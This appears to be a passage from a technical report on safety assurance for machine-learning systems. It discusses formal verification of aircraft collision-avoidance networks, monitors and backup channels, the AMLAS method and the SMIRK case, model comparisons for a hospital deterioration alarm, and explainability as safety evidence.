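Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a verifier called Reluplex and used it to check ten properties of these networks. One was that a network never advises "no turn" if the other aircraft approaches from directly ahead. Another was that it advises a strong right turn if the other aircraft is near and approaches from the left.

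Each network has 300 neurons, so there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of neurons that could be on or off, far too many to try. Reluplex reduces the work as follows:

1. It writes the network and the opposite of the desired property as a set of equations and inequalities. Any solution is a counterexample.
2. It ignores the rule that a neuron passes on zero when its sum is negative, which leaves a problem that a standard method can solve quickly.
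3. It checks whether the solution breaks the ignored rule for any neuron, and adjusts the values to repair it.
4. If a neuron keeps causing trouble, it considers the "on" and "off" cases separately.
5. It keeps narrowing the range of values each neuron can take, which often shows that a neuron is always on or always off and needs no further attention.

Reluplex stops when it finds a counterexample or has shown that none exists. It proved the property about approaching aircraft for all the networks to which that property applied, and the one about the strong right turn for the network it checked. Another property requires that, if the two aircraft are far apart in height and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the next advice is either the same again or no turn. Reluplex found a counterexample to this in one network. For a further property, it ran out of time.

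Random testing could easily have missed that fault, and no amount of testing could have established the other results, because they cover infinitely many situations. But the ten properties do not prove that flight is safe, because they concern single pieces of advice, and avoiding a collision depends on a sequence of advice and on how both aircraft respond. The proofs also assume that the sensors report the other aircraft's position correctly.

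### Limits on size and on what developers can state

Some of Reluplex's proofs took more than a day for a network of 300 neurons. Newer tools solve most of the same problems in seconds or minutes, but Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem belongs to a class with no known method that is fast in every case. The size of network that engineers can verify depends on what they want to prove. The annual competition for these tools has included an image classifier with about 138 million weights, but the task covered only very slight changes to particular pictures. Hadad and colleagues' 2026 guarantees for circuits have the same limit.

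Engineers could prove that slight changes to any of 10,000 photographs never alter a network's answer, but this would guarantee nothing about its answers on the next street a car drives down. Zhao and colleagues say that such proofs cannot by themselves justify a claim about a whole system's safety.

The second limit is that developers can prove only what they can state precisely, and faster tools would not remove it. "The other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching" can be written as ranges of angles and speeds. Nobody can write a similar formula for "the image contains a pedestrian", which is why Salay and Czarnecki leave that task to machine learning. Formal verification therefore works best on networks like those of ACAS Xu, whose inputs are physical quantities and whose designers already had a table of good answers.

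Proofs can also be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini mention errors in the software that produces them and differences between the mathematical description and the real product. For example, a proof about a neural network may treat the weights as exact numbers, while the onboard computer rounds every calculation.

Within these limits, proof can reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose engineers prove that a network always responds correctly in situations that make up 90% of its use, and want to show that it fails less than once in 10,000 cases overall. All its failures must then fall in the remaining 10%, so they only need to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 of those cases. That takes 3,000 failure-free tests from the remaining situations, instead of 30,000 from all situations. The 90% is itself an estimate, so distribution shift could still invalidate the result.

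### Monitors

Developers can also reduce what they have to prove about a network by pairing it with a simpler system. The hospital could add a fixed rule that raises an alert whenever a patient's saturation falls below 90%, whatever the network calculates. As long as the sensor works, the 90-year-old and every other patient with saturation that low would get an alert, so engineers would not have to prove that the network catches these cases. The rule would also cause more false alerts.

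Adelard distinguishes three kinds of monitor. A behaviour monitor, like the hospital's rule, limits what the network's output can do. An environment monitor checks that the network is working in the conditions its developers planned for, such as good light. A health monitor looks for signs of uncertainty inside the network.

Behaviour monitors give the strongest assurance. If a network adjusts the flow through a pipe, and ordinary software or a physical stop keeps the flow within a range that is always safe, the network cannot cause an accident by setting the flow wrongly. Adelard remarks that a random number generator would be just as safe, so developers still have to show that the network is useful. Even a network that is usually wrong may be acceptable if ordinary software can check each answer before anyone uses it, as with a design for a component.

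The other two kinds are less dependable. Detecting that an image is unlike the training data is itself a machine-learning task, and Adelard advises against relying heavily on such detectors at present. It also warns that a network's own confidence score is not a probability. When the hospital's network reports 99% confidence, it may be wrong more or less often than once in every 100 such cases.

Testing a monitor also takes data. If a monitor catches at least 99% of a network's dangerous errors, the network can be 100 times less reliable than the whole system. By the same formula as before, showing this catch rate with 95% confidence requires testing the monitor on about 300 dangerous errors and having it catch them all. A reliable network will take a long time to produce 300 natural errors. Developers can create artificial ones instead, but the monitor may catch those more easily than natural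 ones.

Strict limits also make a network less useful. For example, few people would buy a car that never exceeds walking pace, even though it would be easy to monitor.

### Backup channels and independent failures

A backup channel is a second system that can act when the first one fails. Suppose a network fails to respond to 1 in 1,000 emergencies and its backup to 1 in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1 in 10 million emergencies. Engineers could support the two figures with about 33,000 failure-free tests in total, whereas testing the combined system directly would take 30 million.

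But some situations are difficult for both. Suppose all the failures happen in fog, which is present in 1% of emergencies. In fog, the network fails 10% of the time and the backup 1% of the time, which gives the same overall figures as before. Both then fail in

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1 in 100,000 emergencies,

which is 100 times as often as the simple multiplication suggests. This happens even though, within the fog, neither failure makes the other more likely. Littlewood and Strigini give this as one reason why separately written programs fail together, along with the tendency of different programmers to make similar mistakes.

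In an experiment described by Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a conventional program on a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Neural networks trained on the same data may be even more likely to fail together, because none of them will have learned from situations missing from that data.

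Testing can hardly rule out dependence between reliable systems, though it can expose it between unreliable ones. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails about once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, which is 1,000 times as often as independence would imply. Engineers could run the system for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. Researchers on neural networks were slow to address joint failures. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019) reviewed 83 papers published from 2011 to 2018, and none of them focused on preventing several parts of a system from failing for the same reason.

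A very simple backup makes the argument easier. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a two-channel design that gives engineers a simple formula for their confidence in the whole system. The first channel is complex and sometimes fails, while the second, the backup, is so simple that it may have no faults at all. If the first fails in 1 of every 1,000 emergencies and there is a 1% chance that the second contains any fault, the chance that both fail in a given emergency is at most 1 in 100,000. This calculation still holds in fog, because a backup without faults works there too. But engineers need good evidence for the 1%, and ordinary testing cannot provide it, since a program can pass many tests and still contain a fault.

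For many networks, Adelard considers it unlikely that a conventional backup could do the same job, because developers would have used it in the first place. But the backup can do an easier job, such as stopping a car for any solid object ahead without identifying whether it is a pedestrian. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in which a smaller network, simple enough to verify formally, takes over when the main one is uncertain. This works only if the main network's uncertainty estimates are reliable and there is a safe action simple enough for the smaller network to choose. An aircraft in flight, for example, cannot stop as a car usually can.

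### Whether interpretable models escape these limits

The formula 3/*p* does not depend on the type of model. If failure-free operation were the only evidence, a three-line rule list for an aircraft would need the same 3 billion hours of it as a neural network. A rule list used on a hospital ward would also be just as vulnerable as a neural network to a change in the patients or a sensor stuck at 98%.

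Interpretable models allow additional kinds of evidence. A doctor can find the gap in the hospital's rule list by reading it, without testing it on any patients. She can also see where the model's answer changes, so no change is hidden between test points. This inspection might raise an assessor's initial confidence from 50% to 80%, which, according to the earlier table, would nearly halve the testing needed.

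But nobody has measured how large that increase should be, and the apartment-price experiment showed that people could see a model's weights and still miss its mistake. Littlewood and Strigini are similarly cautious about the claim that a design is simple enough to trust by inspection. To support it, engineers would need statistics on how often similar simple designs turned out to have faults.

Exhaustive analysis is a stronger advantage because it does not depend on anyone's attention, but it is an advantage of small models in general, not just interpretable ones. Few people could read an ACAS Xu network, yet Reluplex could check it for every situation in a given range. When the inputs are a few physical quantities, developers may therefore be able to get much of this evidence for a small network too, so the interpretable model's readability gives it less of an advantage. It has a much greater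 advantage over a network with millions of weights, which nobody can read and current tools can verify only in small regions. But those networks mostly process camera images, a task for which no interpretable model exists.

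## Recording why a neural network was chosen

An assessor can judge a team's choice of a neural network only if the team wrote down its reasons, however carefully it weighed test results, proofs and readability. AMLAS, a University of York method for building the safety case for a machine-learning component, tells developers where to record those reasons. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method in full, and Paterson and colleagues (2025) describe it again using the example of a car that recognises road signs. Organisations in healthcare and transport use the method, according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*.

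### The six stages of AMLAS

Developers go through six stages and write part of the safety argument at each one:

1. **Scoping.** They work out which of the whole system's safety requirements the machine-learning component has to meet.
2. **Requirements.** They turn these into requirements they can measure. For example, "identify pedestrians in their correct position" becomes a limit on how much larger than the pedestrian the detector's box may be.
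3. **Data management.** They collect separate data for training, internal testing and final verification.
4. **Model learning.** They choose a type of model, train several candidates and select one.
5. **Verification.** People who are sufficiently independent of the developers test the model on data the developers have not seen, or prove some of its properties.
6. **Deployment.** They install the model and test it as part of the whole system.

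If a stage fails, the developers go back to an earlier one. For example, a team whose detector often fails in bright sunlight may have to collect more pictures taken in those conditions. Hawkins and colleagues wrote the method mainly for models that learn from labelled examples, but *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to models that learn by trial and error.

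### The model development log

Model learning starts with choosing a type of model, such as a decision tree or a neural network. Developers have to record the reason for their choice in the model development log. They also record later decisions there, such as which training software to use and where to set the cut-off for an alert, and how each decision affects the model's performance or robustness.

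The log then serves as evidence for three of the claims in the safety argument:

| Claim | What developers have to show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| G4.2 | The selected model meets its safety requirements on the internal test data | Test results |
| G4.5 | The type of model is appropriate | Development log |
| G4.6 | The model's parameters are appropriate | Development log |
| G4.7 | The development process is appropriate | Development log |

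Keeping these claims separate prevents good work on one from hiding a lack of support for another. A team could tune a network well and follow a careful process even though a rule list would have been better.

Hawkins and colleagues give two examples of reasons for choosing a type of model. The first is that decision trees and random forests have predicted the course of illnesses very well and, when there are few inputs, let clinicians understand the basis for a decision, so they may be more appropriate than neural networks. Clinicians can understand a small decision tree in this way, but not a random forest. Their second example is that deep neural networks can extract features from images, which makes them suitable for a car's camera. Both examples fit the evidence on accuracy, which favours neural networks much more clearly for images than for tabular data.

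### How much the claim about model type demands

Hawkins and colleagues tell developers to choose the "most appropriate" type of model, which implies comparing types. But claim G4.5 is only that the type is appropriate. If a rule list and a neural network both meet the safety requirements, a team could make this claim about either.

Developers may also base the choice on expert knowledge and past experience, the kind of support that the UK Ministry of Defence ranks lowest. They can ignore the advice about decision trees because it is an example, not a requirement of the method. They must compare candidate models, but these are typically versions of the type they have already selected.

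Another example in the guidance describes adding a penalty for each neuron so that training produces the simplest model that meets the requirements. The penalty might shrink a network from 2,000 neurons to 500, but nobody could interpret the smaller network either.

In the 2025 example, the developers choose YOLO, a widely used neural network for detecting objects, because it has already worked in a similar setting. They record this reason in the log along with YOLO's known benefits and problems. To save time, they may start with the weights of a network trained for a self-driving truck, reasoning that cars and trucks encounter similar scenes.

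This is a sensible way to choose an object detector, since no interpretable model does the job. But it shows only that YOLO is a reasonable choice. The developers still have to show that the two settings are similar enough, since a truck's camera, for example, usually sits higher than a car's. The same reasoning would be much weaker in a hospital. If a team chose a neural network for a table of patient readings because another hospital uses one, the team still wouldn't know whether an interpretable model does just as well.

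Paterson and colleagues mention interpretability, along with reusability, as a practical concern that can influence the design as long as the model still meets its safety requirements. Rudin, Salay and Czarnecki would give interpretability more weight, because people who read a model may notice a danger that the requirements don't cover.

A team could support G4.5 with one sentence about past experience, so the strength of the claim depends largely on what the assessor will accept. A method meant for many industries can hardly prescribe the right comparison for each, but assessors can always ask for one.

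### What the SMIRK safety case recorded

SMIRK is an emergency braking system that runs in a car simulator. Its radar detects objects ahead, and a neural network uses the camera image to decide whether each object is a pedestrian. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published SMIRK's complete safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, which they believe is the first full use of AMLAS by people who did not invent it.

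They chose YOLOv5s, a version of YOLO with about 7.5 million parameters, because the supplier's published tests suggested it had the best balance of speed and accuracy among the YOLOv5 versions. They then checked that it worked in their own setup. They did not compare it with any other kind of model or say why they needed a neural network.

For a real road, one sentence would have been enough to explain why a neural network was chosen. But SMIRK's simulated road contains only pedestrians and simple shapes such as cones and spheres, and only one appears at a time. A much simpler model might have told them apart. It might not even have needed the camera, because all the simulated pedestrians share one radar signature and all the shapes share another. Such a model would probably have been useless on a real road, so a comparison between types of model also has to use realistic data.

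The safety argument cites the development log as the record of why the model type is appropriate. However, the log starts with preparing the data for YOLOv5, after the team had chosen the model type, and the reason for that choice is in the section before the log. The argument also omits the AMLAS claim about the development process. The log is more informative about later decisions. For example, it records that the team set the cut-off at 0.448 to keep false detections to 0.1% of images.

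Borg and colleagues justified the network with tests, including separate results for different groups of pedestrians. They did not use explainability to justify it, and the network gives no explanations of its outputs. They also added an anomaly detector, which rejects objects that look unlike the training data so that the car does not brake for a cone. The table shows how many images of each pedestrian the system missed in the final verification.

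| Pedestrian | Missed without the anomaly detector | Missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 74 (0.1%) | 87 (0.1%) |
| Man | 54 (0.1%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
| Child | 4,126 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |

Most of the missed children were more than 80 metres away, beyond the range SMIRK has to cover. The man was a construction worker, and the anomaly detector probably rejected him because the training data contained only adults in casual or business clothes. SMIRK still met its requirements, which limited the average miss rate across all pedestrians. A record that gave only this average would not have shown that a safety measure had made the system much worse at recognising one kind of person.

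### A fuller record for an invented alarm

Suppose a hospital wants an alarm for deteriorating patients and is choosing between a neural network and an explainable boosting machine, which is an interpretable model. All the figures for this alarm are invented.

Before training either model, the team should write down the largest acceptable share of deteriorating patients missed, the number of false alerts that nurses can handle, and how early an alert has to come. In the tests below, the interpretable model misses 14% of deteriorating patients and the network misses 11%. Only the network would meet a limit of 13%, but both would meet a limit of 16%. If the team set the limit after seeing these results, it could choose whether the network looked necessary.

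Next, the team lists the candidates and says why it included or rejected each one. The list should contain the method the hospital already uses and at least one interpretable model given the same inputs as the network.

Each candidate then needs a similar amount of work. The team might record in the log that it spent three weeks on each model and tried 200 combinations of settings for each. As part of the work on the interpretable model, doctors should read its curves so that the team can correct any faults the doctors find in the data and retrain both models.

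The team also has to record which score it used to pick the best version of each model. YOLOv5's default score depends mostly on how tightly boxes fit around objects. Borg and colleagues replaced it with a simpler one that counts any box with enough overlap as correct. They warn that such a score involves fundamental trade-offs, so the whole team has to agree on it.

Finally, the team tests both models on 2,000 patients who deteriorated, setting the cut-offs so that both raise the same number of false alerts on other patients.

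| | Network catches | Network misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model catches | 1,680 | 40 | 1,720 |
| Interpretable model misses | 100 | 180 | 280 |
| Total | 1,780 | 220 | 2,000 |

The network's advantage comes entirely from the 140 patients on whom the models disagree. It catches 100 whom the interpretable model misses, and misses 40 whom the interpretable model catches. The gain is (100 − 40)/2,000, or 3 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is

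1.96 × √(100 + 40 − 60²/2,000) / 2,000 ≈ 1.2 percentage points,

so the true gain is probably between about 1.8 and 4.2 points. If 500 patients deteriorate each year, the network would catch about 15 more of them, or somewhere between 9 and 21.

The record should include all four counts, because the two totals of 280 and 220 don't show how often the models disagreed. Treating the results as if they came from two separate groups of patients would give a much wider interval, from about 1 to 5 points.

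### The patients whom only one model catches

Before accepting the network, the team should find out who the 40 patients are that only the interpretable model catches.

The 40 patients may be borderline cases. To check, the team could retrain the network from a different random starting point. If the two versions disagree with each other about as often as the network and the interpretable model do, and the 40 patients have nothing obvious in common, they are probably borderline. The net gain of 60 patients then counts in the network's favour.

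But suppose 36 of the 40 are over 85 and breathe slowly. Of the 100 such patients in the test, the interpretable model missed 15 and the network missed 50. The hospital should not use the network alone for this group. It knows every patient's age and breathing rate, so it could use the interpretable model for these patients and the network for everyone else. That would reduce total misses from 220 to 185. The team would have to confirm this on new patients, because it designed the combination after seeing these results.

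The 40 could also be in more danger than the 100. Suppose doctors review the records and judge that 20 of the 40 would have died without an alert, compared with 10 of the 100, because nurses would have noticed most of the others anyway. Using the network would then catch 60 more patients but save 10 fewer lives. The difference between 20 and 10 could be due to chance, so the team should collect more cases. Until then, the team has no good reason to prefer the network.

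### Whether the gain pays for the weaker evidence

Even if the 40 are borderline cases, the hospital loses ways to check for danger by choosing the network. Doctors can read the interpretable model's curves, change one that looks wrong and know what the change will do. Engineers can also calculate the most its predictions could differ from those of a model they already trust. The team should record which of these checks it can no longer make and what dangers they might have revealed.

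For example, doctors tend to order blood gas tests for patients who are already getting worse. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes a real deterioration alarm that accounts for this by discarding results after 24 hours. A network that relied on these tests could do well on past records but raise many of its alerts only after a doctor had become worried. An explainable boosting machine could show the same reliance in a curve that someone might question.

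A rough calculation can show how much this risk matters. Suppose there is a probability *q* that the network has a hidden fault of this kind, which would make it miss an extra 20 of every 100 deteriorating patients in time to help them. To keep the calculation simple, assume that the team would have found and corrected the same fault in the interpretable model. The expected gain from choosing the network, in percentage points, is then

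3 − 20*q*.

| Situation | Chance of a fault | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has looked for faults | 20% | −1.0 |
| The team used an explanation method that exposes 60% of faults, and found none | 9% | +1.2 |
| As above, but the team recognises only half the faults it exposes | 15% | 0 |

The chances of a fault come from the earlier examples of using explanations to search for faults. In this calculation, explaining the network can change the decision, because a search that finds nothing makes a hidden fault less likely. But the result depends heavily on guesses. If the true gain were 1.8 points instead of 3, the network would be better only if the chance of a fault were below 9%. The assumption about the interpretable model is also generous, since people often miss faults in models they can read.

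The team can replace some of these guesses with evidence by testing both models at another hospital. If the network misses 16% of deteriorating patients there and the interpretable model misses 15%, the network's advantage has disappeared and the hospital should choose the interpretable model. If the 3-point gain remains and doctors receive the alerts early enough, the case for the network is much stronger.

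### Safeguards and reopening the decision

A team that chooses the network can make up for some of the lost evidence. Hawkins and colleagues allow developers to place fewer demands on a machine-learning component if another part of the system provides a backup without using machine learning. The fixed rule described earlier, which raises an alert for any oxygen saturation below 90%, would qualify as a backup, but the explainable boosting machine would not because it also learned from data. The hospital could still run the explainable boosting machine in the background and have a doctor review the cases in which it disagrees with the network.

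The hospital could also raise an alert whenever either model does. In the test, this would have reduced missed patients to 180, fewer than either model missed alone. Nurses would also have to handle the false alerts that only the interpretable model raises, so the team would need to check that the total stays within the limit. The team also has to test any safeguard on each group of patients separately, as SMIRK's anomaly detector shows.

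The record should also say what would make the hospital reconsider its choice. For this alarm, the team might list these events:

- An audit finds that the network misses more than 13% of deteriorating patients.
- The hospital buys new monitors or starts to treat a different group of patients.
- Someone builds an interpretable model that performs as well as the network.
- The supplier changes the network.

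The last of these can happen without the hospital's agreement. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that companies that rely on another firm's language model may not control when it changes. A hospital that buys its alarm could have the same problem, so its contract should require the supplier to announce changes far enough in advance to allow new tests.

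### Weak comparators

The easiest way to make a network look necessary is to compare it with a poor alternative. Real alarms for deteriorating hospital patients show how much the choice of alternative matters. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, tested six such alarms on the records of 362,926 hospital stays. The table shows three of them, at cut-offs that make them about equally sensitive.

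| Score | Type | Stays with an alert | Deteriorating patients caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | Boosted trees | 20.3% | 83.8% |
| NEWS | Points that a nurse can add up by hand | 31.8% | 84.2% |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Proprietary AI model | 33.5% | 82.0% |

A hospital that assumed AI was more accurate might have replaced NEWS with the Epic index, which raised alerts for more patients and caught fewer of those who deteriorated. But simple scores are not always good enough. eCART caught almost as many deteriorating patients as NEWS and raised alerts in about a third fewer stays. Some of eCART's developers helped run this comparison.

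NEWS is a fair comparator for a hospital that already uses it and is considering buying eCART, but a weak one for the claim that only a black box performs well enough. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* points out that the current version, NEWS2, is based on expert opinion and does not use age, frailty or laboratory results. Churpek and colleagues gave eCART 97 inputs, including laboratory results and trends over time, and tuned it carefully. They compared it with an earlier version of eCART, NEWS and an older score similar to NEWS, but not with a new interpretable model that used all 97 inputs.

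On records from 21 hospitals, eCART had an AUC of 0.834 and NEWS had 0.766. If an explainable boosting machine with the same 97 inputs as eCART had reached 0.825, nearly nine-tenths of eCART's lead over NEWS would have been available without a black box. Rudin's proposal that companies publish the accuracy of interpretable methods would have little effect if companies could compare their model with an interpretable one that uses far fewer inputs.

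### Reasons written after the event

A team may also choose a network out of habit and look for reasons only when the safety case is due. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, which applies AMLAS to a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, warns against adding safety work at the end of a project. A record written late is especially unreliable about the choice of model, because by then the team has spent months improving the network and has little reason to work as hard on an alternative.

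An assessor can look for signs that the team chose the network first and justified it afterwards, such as an interpretable model trained only after the network was finished, or a requirement that the network only just meets. Dated entries make these signs easier to spot. Borg and colleagues published SMIRK's evidence in a system that stores every change, so anyone can check when the team added each part.

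Knowing who made each decision also helps, but companies may not want to disclose it. SMIRK's industrial partners were so worried about liability that the project largely removed the record of which partner had contributed what. An assessor with questions about such a log may be unable to find anyone to answer them.

Early experiments do not have to follow the full method. Borg and colleagues built a prototype before they applied AMLAS, and found that this sped up the later safety work. If a team has already chosen a network because its engineers know how to use one, it can record that reason in the log with the date, then run the missing comparison. An assessor will find this record more useful than reasons the team invented later.

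## Explaining a model's behaviour to safety assessors

An assessor cannot learn how a neural network behaves from a log of why a team chose it. Borg (2019) argued in *Explainability First!* that explanations come first for external assessors, because a safety case needs hard evidence. But he wanted developers to explain why a system is safe, which differs from explaining how its network reaches an answer. The SMIRK safety case, which he later helped write, relied on tests instead. Developers who do explain a network's outputs have to show the assessor what the explanations prove.

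### A template for the argument

In 2020, Ward and Habli proposed a reusable argument for this part of a safety case. Its main claim is that a given model is sufficiently interpretable in a given context, and the developers fill in the model, the context and the kind of interpretability. Ward and Habli use "interpretable" broadly, so a post-hoc explanation can also satisfy the claim. The developers first have to say why the project needs interpretability, for example because someone will have to investigate accidents.

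They then argue for three further claims:

- The method is right. It gives the kind of explanation that the main claim calls for, and it matches the model's workings closely enough.
- The context is right. The explanation reaches the people who need it, at a time and in a setting where they can use it.
- The format is right. Those people can understand it.

Suppose the hospital monitor shows the nurse which reading contributed most to each alert. The method is right if the monitor identifies the correct reading. The context is right if the message appears at the bedside with the alert, and the format is right if it displays "breathing rate" instead of a list of SHAP values. An explanation can meet one of these criteria and fail another, for example if it is accurate but arrives ten minutes late.

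Developers need separate evidence for each claim. Ward and Habli warn against treating users' satisfaction as evidence of fidelity. They add that even a high-fidelity explanation can mislead, because several different explanations may fit the model equally well, and a small change in the input may change the explanation.

They also match explanations to the stages of development, with a new version of the safety argument at each stage:

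| Version of the argument | Stage | Kind of explanation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | Data management | Global or local | Find weaknesses in the data |
| First interim | Model learning | Global | Help design the model |
| Second interim | Verification | Global or local | Find weaknesses in the model |
| Operational | Deployment | Local | Understand individual decisions |

The template does not define when a model is "sufficiently" interpretable, so the developers have to propose a level for each purpose, and the assessor has to judge it. For example, a decision tree that agrees with a network for 95% of patients may be good enough to help developers improve the design, but not to show that the network treats very old patients safely.

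### The retinal system

Ward and Habli illustrate the template with DeepMind's system for diagnosing eye disease. They worked from DeepMind's published paper, so the example shows how someone could fill in the template afterwards, not that DeepMind's engineers used it. They had not yet tried the template with practitioners and named that as the next step.

As described earlier, the first network draws a map of the retina's tissues. The second uses it to produce a diagnosis and a recommendation for referral, with its confidence in each. Ward and Habli fill in the template like this:

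| Part of the argument | Retinal system |
|---|---|
| Main claim | Clinicians can follow the logic of the whole system |
| Method | The system draws a map and then makes a diagnosis, much as clinicians do |
| Audience | Retinal clinicians |
| Time and setting | With every diagnosis, in the clinic |
| Format | The steps themselves, including the map |

They say that this method is "by definition faithful", because its explanation of the system's logic is the logic itself. The claim is true of the order of the steps. If the second network receives only the map, anything in the scan that affects the diagnosis must do so through the map. An engineer can see this from how the networks are connected, without a post-hoc explanation.

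It is not true of what happens within each step. Suppose the system makes 70 wrong diagnoses in 1,000 scans, 40 because the first network drew the map wrongly and 30 because the second network misread a correct map. A doctor who compares each map with its scan could catch at most the first 40. She would notice the other 30 only by making her own diagnosis, because their maps are correct.

The second network might also use the map in a way no doctor would. Like the concept labels described earlier, a tissue map could carry hidden information, such as traces of the scanner that made the image, and the second network could learn to associate that scanner with a disease. The system would still draw a map and then make a diagnosis, as clinicians do, but it would base the diagnosis on the scanner rather than the eye.

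An assessor should therefore split the claim about fidelity into three. The wiring diagram is enough to show the order of the steps. Developers can show that the maps are accurate by comparing them with maps drawn by specialists. They can find out how the second network uses a map by editing one, for instance by erasing an area of fluid, and seeing whether the diagnosis changes as a specialist would expect. The map makes both tests easier, which is an advantage over a single network that goes straight from scan to diagnosis.

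### Five uses of an explanation

An explanation that serves one purpose may be useless for another. In *Interpretability requirements*, Ward contrasts a project that has to explain accidents afterwards, perhaps for legal reasons, with one that cannot allow any accidents. Developers on the second project need to predict what the model will do. The table gives an example of each main use of explanations, with the evidence an assessor could reasonably expect.

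| Use | Example | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Setting requirements | Doctors see that a model treats asthma as protective, so the team adds a requirement for asthma patients | The new requirement and a test of it |
| Debugging | A heatmap suggests that an X-ray network relies on the word "portable" | After retraining, erasing the word no longer changes the answer |
| Verification | Engineers use a small circuit to show how a network treats patients who breathe slowly | A measured or proven limit on the circuit's error for those patients |
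| Operation | A nurse learns that breathing rate caused an alert and counts the breaths | A trial in which nurses catch more errors |
| Accident investigation | A hospital works out which readings prevented an alert for a patient who died | Stored readings and the same version of the network, which together reproduce the original output |

Fidelity matters least in debugging. If a heatmap wrongly suggests that a network relies on a label, the team wastes a day on an experiment that finds nothing. In verification, the same mistake could put a false statement into the safety case.

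Explanations used to investigate accidents have little bearing on whether a system is safe enough to introduce. They may help prevent a second accident, but developers have to justify the risk of the first with other evidence.

### A model for taking patients off ventilators

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) goes beyond a template and presents part of a safety argument for a real model. The model uses 25 inputs from intensive-care records to predict whether a patient on a ventilator will be ready to have their breathing tube removed within the next hour. If doctors remove the tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently, but waiting too long puts the patient at risk of complications such as pneumonia.

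Jia and colleagues treat explainability as one of six things that affect safety, along with performance, robustness, data management, user interface design and other safety controls. They draw the six as the axes of a hexagonal chart and suggest that the area inside could serve as a rough measure of safety. An assessor should not use this area as a score. A system with full marks on five axes and zero for robustness would still fill two-thirds of the hexagon. With zeros on two axes, it would fill half if they were neighbours and a third if they were not, so the area depends on the order of the axes.

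They chose a convolutional neural network, a type that looks for local patterns in its input, because it had the highest AUC:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Convolutional neural network | 0.923 |
| Logistic regression | 0.827 |
| Support vector machine | 0.826 |
| Decision tree | 0.808 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.784 |
| Random forest | 0.748 |

The lead of nearly 0.1 over logistic regression is large. Jia and colleagues say that they would prefer an interpretable model if it performed about as well, and that developers should record this trade-off in the safety case. But they did not test an additive model, a type they list as interpretable. Their random forest also did worse than a single decision tree, which is unusual and may mean that they did not tune the alternatives much. An assessor could fairly ask for a stronger comparison before accepting that the task needs a neural network.

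They then used three explanation methods, each for a different claim.

#### Choosing the training data

The team had to decide whether to train on patients whose breathing tube was put back within 48 hours of its removal. Doctors may have removed these patients' tubes too early, so a network trained on them could learn the doctors' mistakes. The team trained one network with these patients and one without, then randomly chose a test patient for whom the two networks' predictions differed. The second network correctly predicted that this patient still needed the ventilator.

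To find out why the other network was wrong, the team used influence functions. These estimate how the error on a test patient *t* would change if a training patient *z* counted slightly more:

influence = −∇*L*(*t*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

Here *L* is the network's error on a patient, and ∇*L* is how that error changes with each weight. *H* describes how the total error curves as the weights change. A positive result means counting *z* more heavily in training would make the prediction for *t* worse. Three of the 15 most harmful training patients had needed the tube again, and among the most influential patients who had needed it again, more were harmful than helpful. The team left them all out.

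This was a reasonable decision, but the influence functions give it little support. Finding three such patients out of 15 is striking only if they made up much less than a fifth of the training data. One test patient also cannot show which network is better. The team could have counted how often each network was right across all the patients on whom the networks disagreed, without using an explanation method.

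#### Checking the model against medical knowledge

The second method, DeepLIFT, compares each neuron's activity for a patient with its activity for a reference input, and divides the difference in the output among the inputs. On average across the dataset, the most important inputs were how sedated the patient was, the share of oxygen in the air supplied, the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures. Age, gender and ethnicity hardly mattered. Clinicians agreed with this ranking, and it was consistent with published checklists.

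The ranking is some evidence that the network has not learned something absurd. If the most important input had been the day of the week, the team would have had to investigate. But the ranking is an average, so it can hide an input that matters a great deal for a few patients, as age does in the hospital monitor's network. The ranking also depends on the reference input, as SHAP's results do. Jia and colleagues used the lowest recorded value of every input, a combination that probably no living patient has.

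#### Testing robustness

The third method searches for counterfactuals, which are altered versions of a patient's data that would change the network's prediction. The team tried it on one patient, a 78-year-old woman.

| | Real patient | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's output (above 0.5 means keep ventilating) | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Number of inputs changed | – | 5 | 9 | 5 |
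| Trial of breathing unaided | No result | Completed | Completed | Completed |
| Pressure kept in the lungs after each breath | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Oxygen pressure in the blood | 124 | 108 | 118 | 124 |

Jia and colleagues' search found two ways to change the prediction by changing five inputs, but it did not rule out a way that needs fewer. It therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that the network is robust for this patient because at least five inputs have to change before the prediction does. All three versions include a completed breathing trial, which might be enough by itself to change the prediction. Version 1 also lowers the oxygen in the patient's blood without changing the oxygen supplied. That is unlikely to make her readier to breathe alone, so the software may have changed more inputs than it needed to.

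The team could check by changing only the breathing trial and running the network again. Even if that reversed the prediction, the network would not necessarily be at fault, since a doctor would also give a completed trial a lot of weight. Knowing how many inputs have to change to reverse a prediction helps an assessor only if somebody has said which changes ought to matter.

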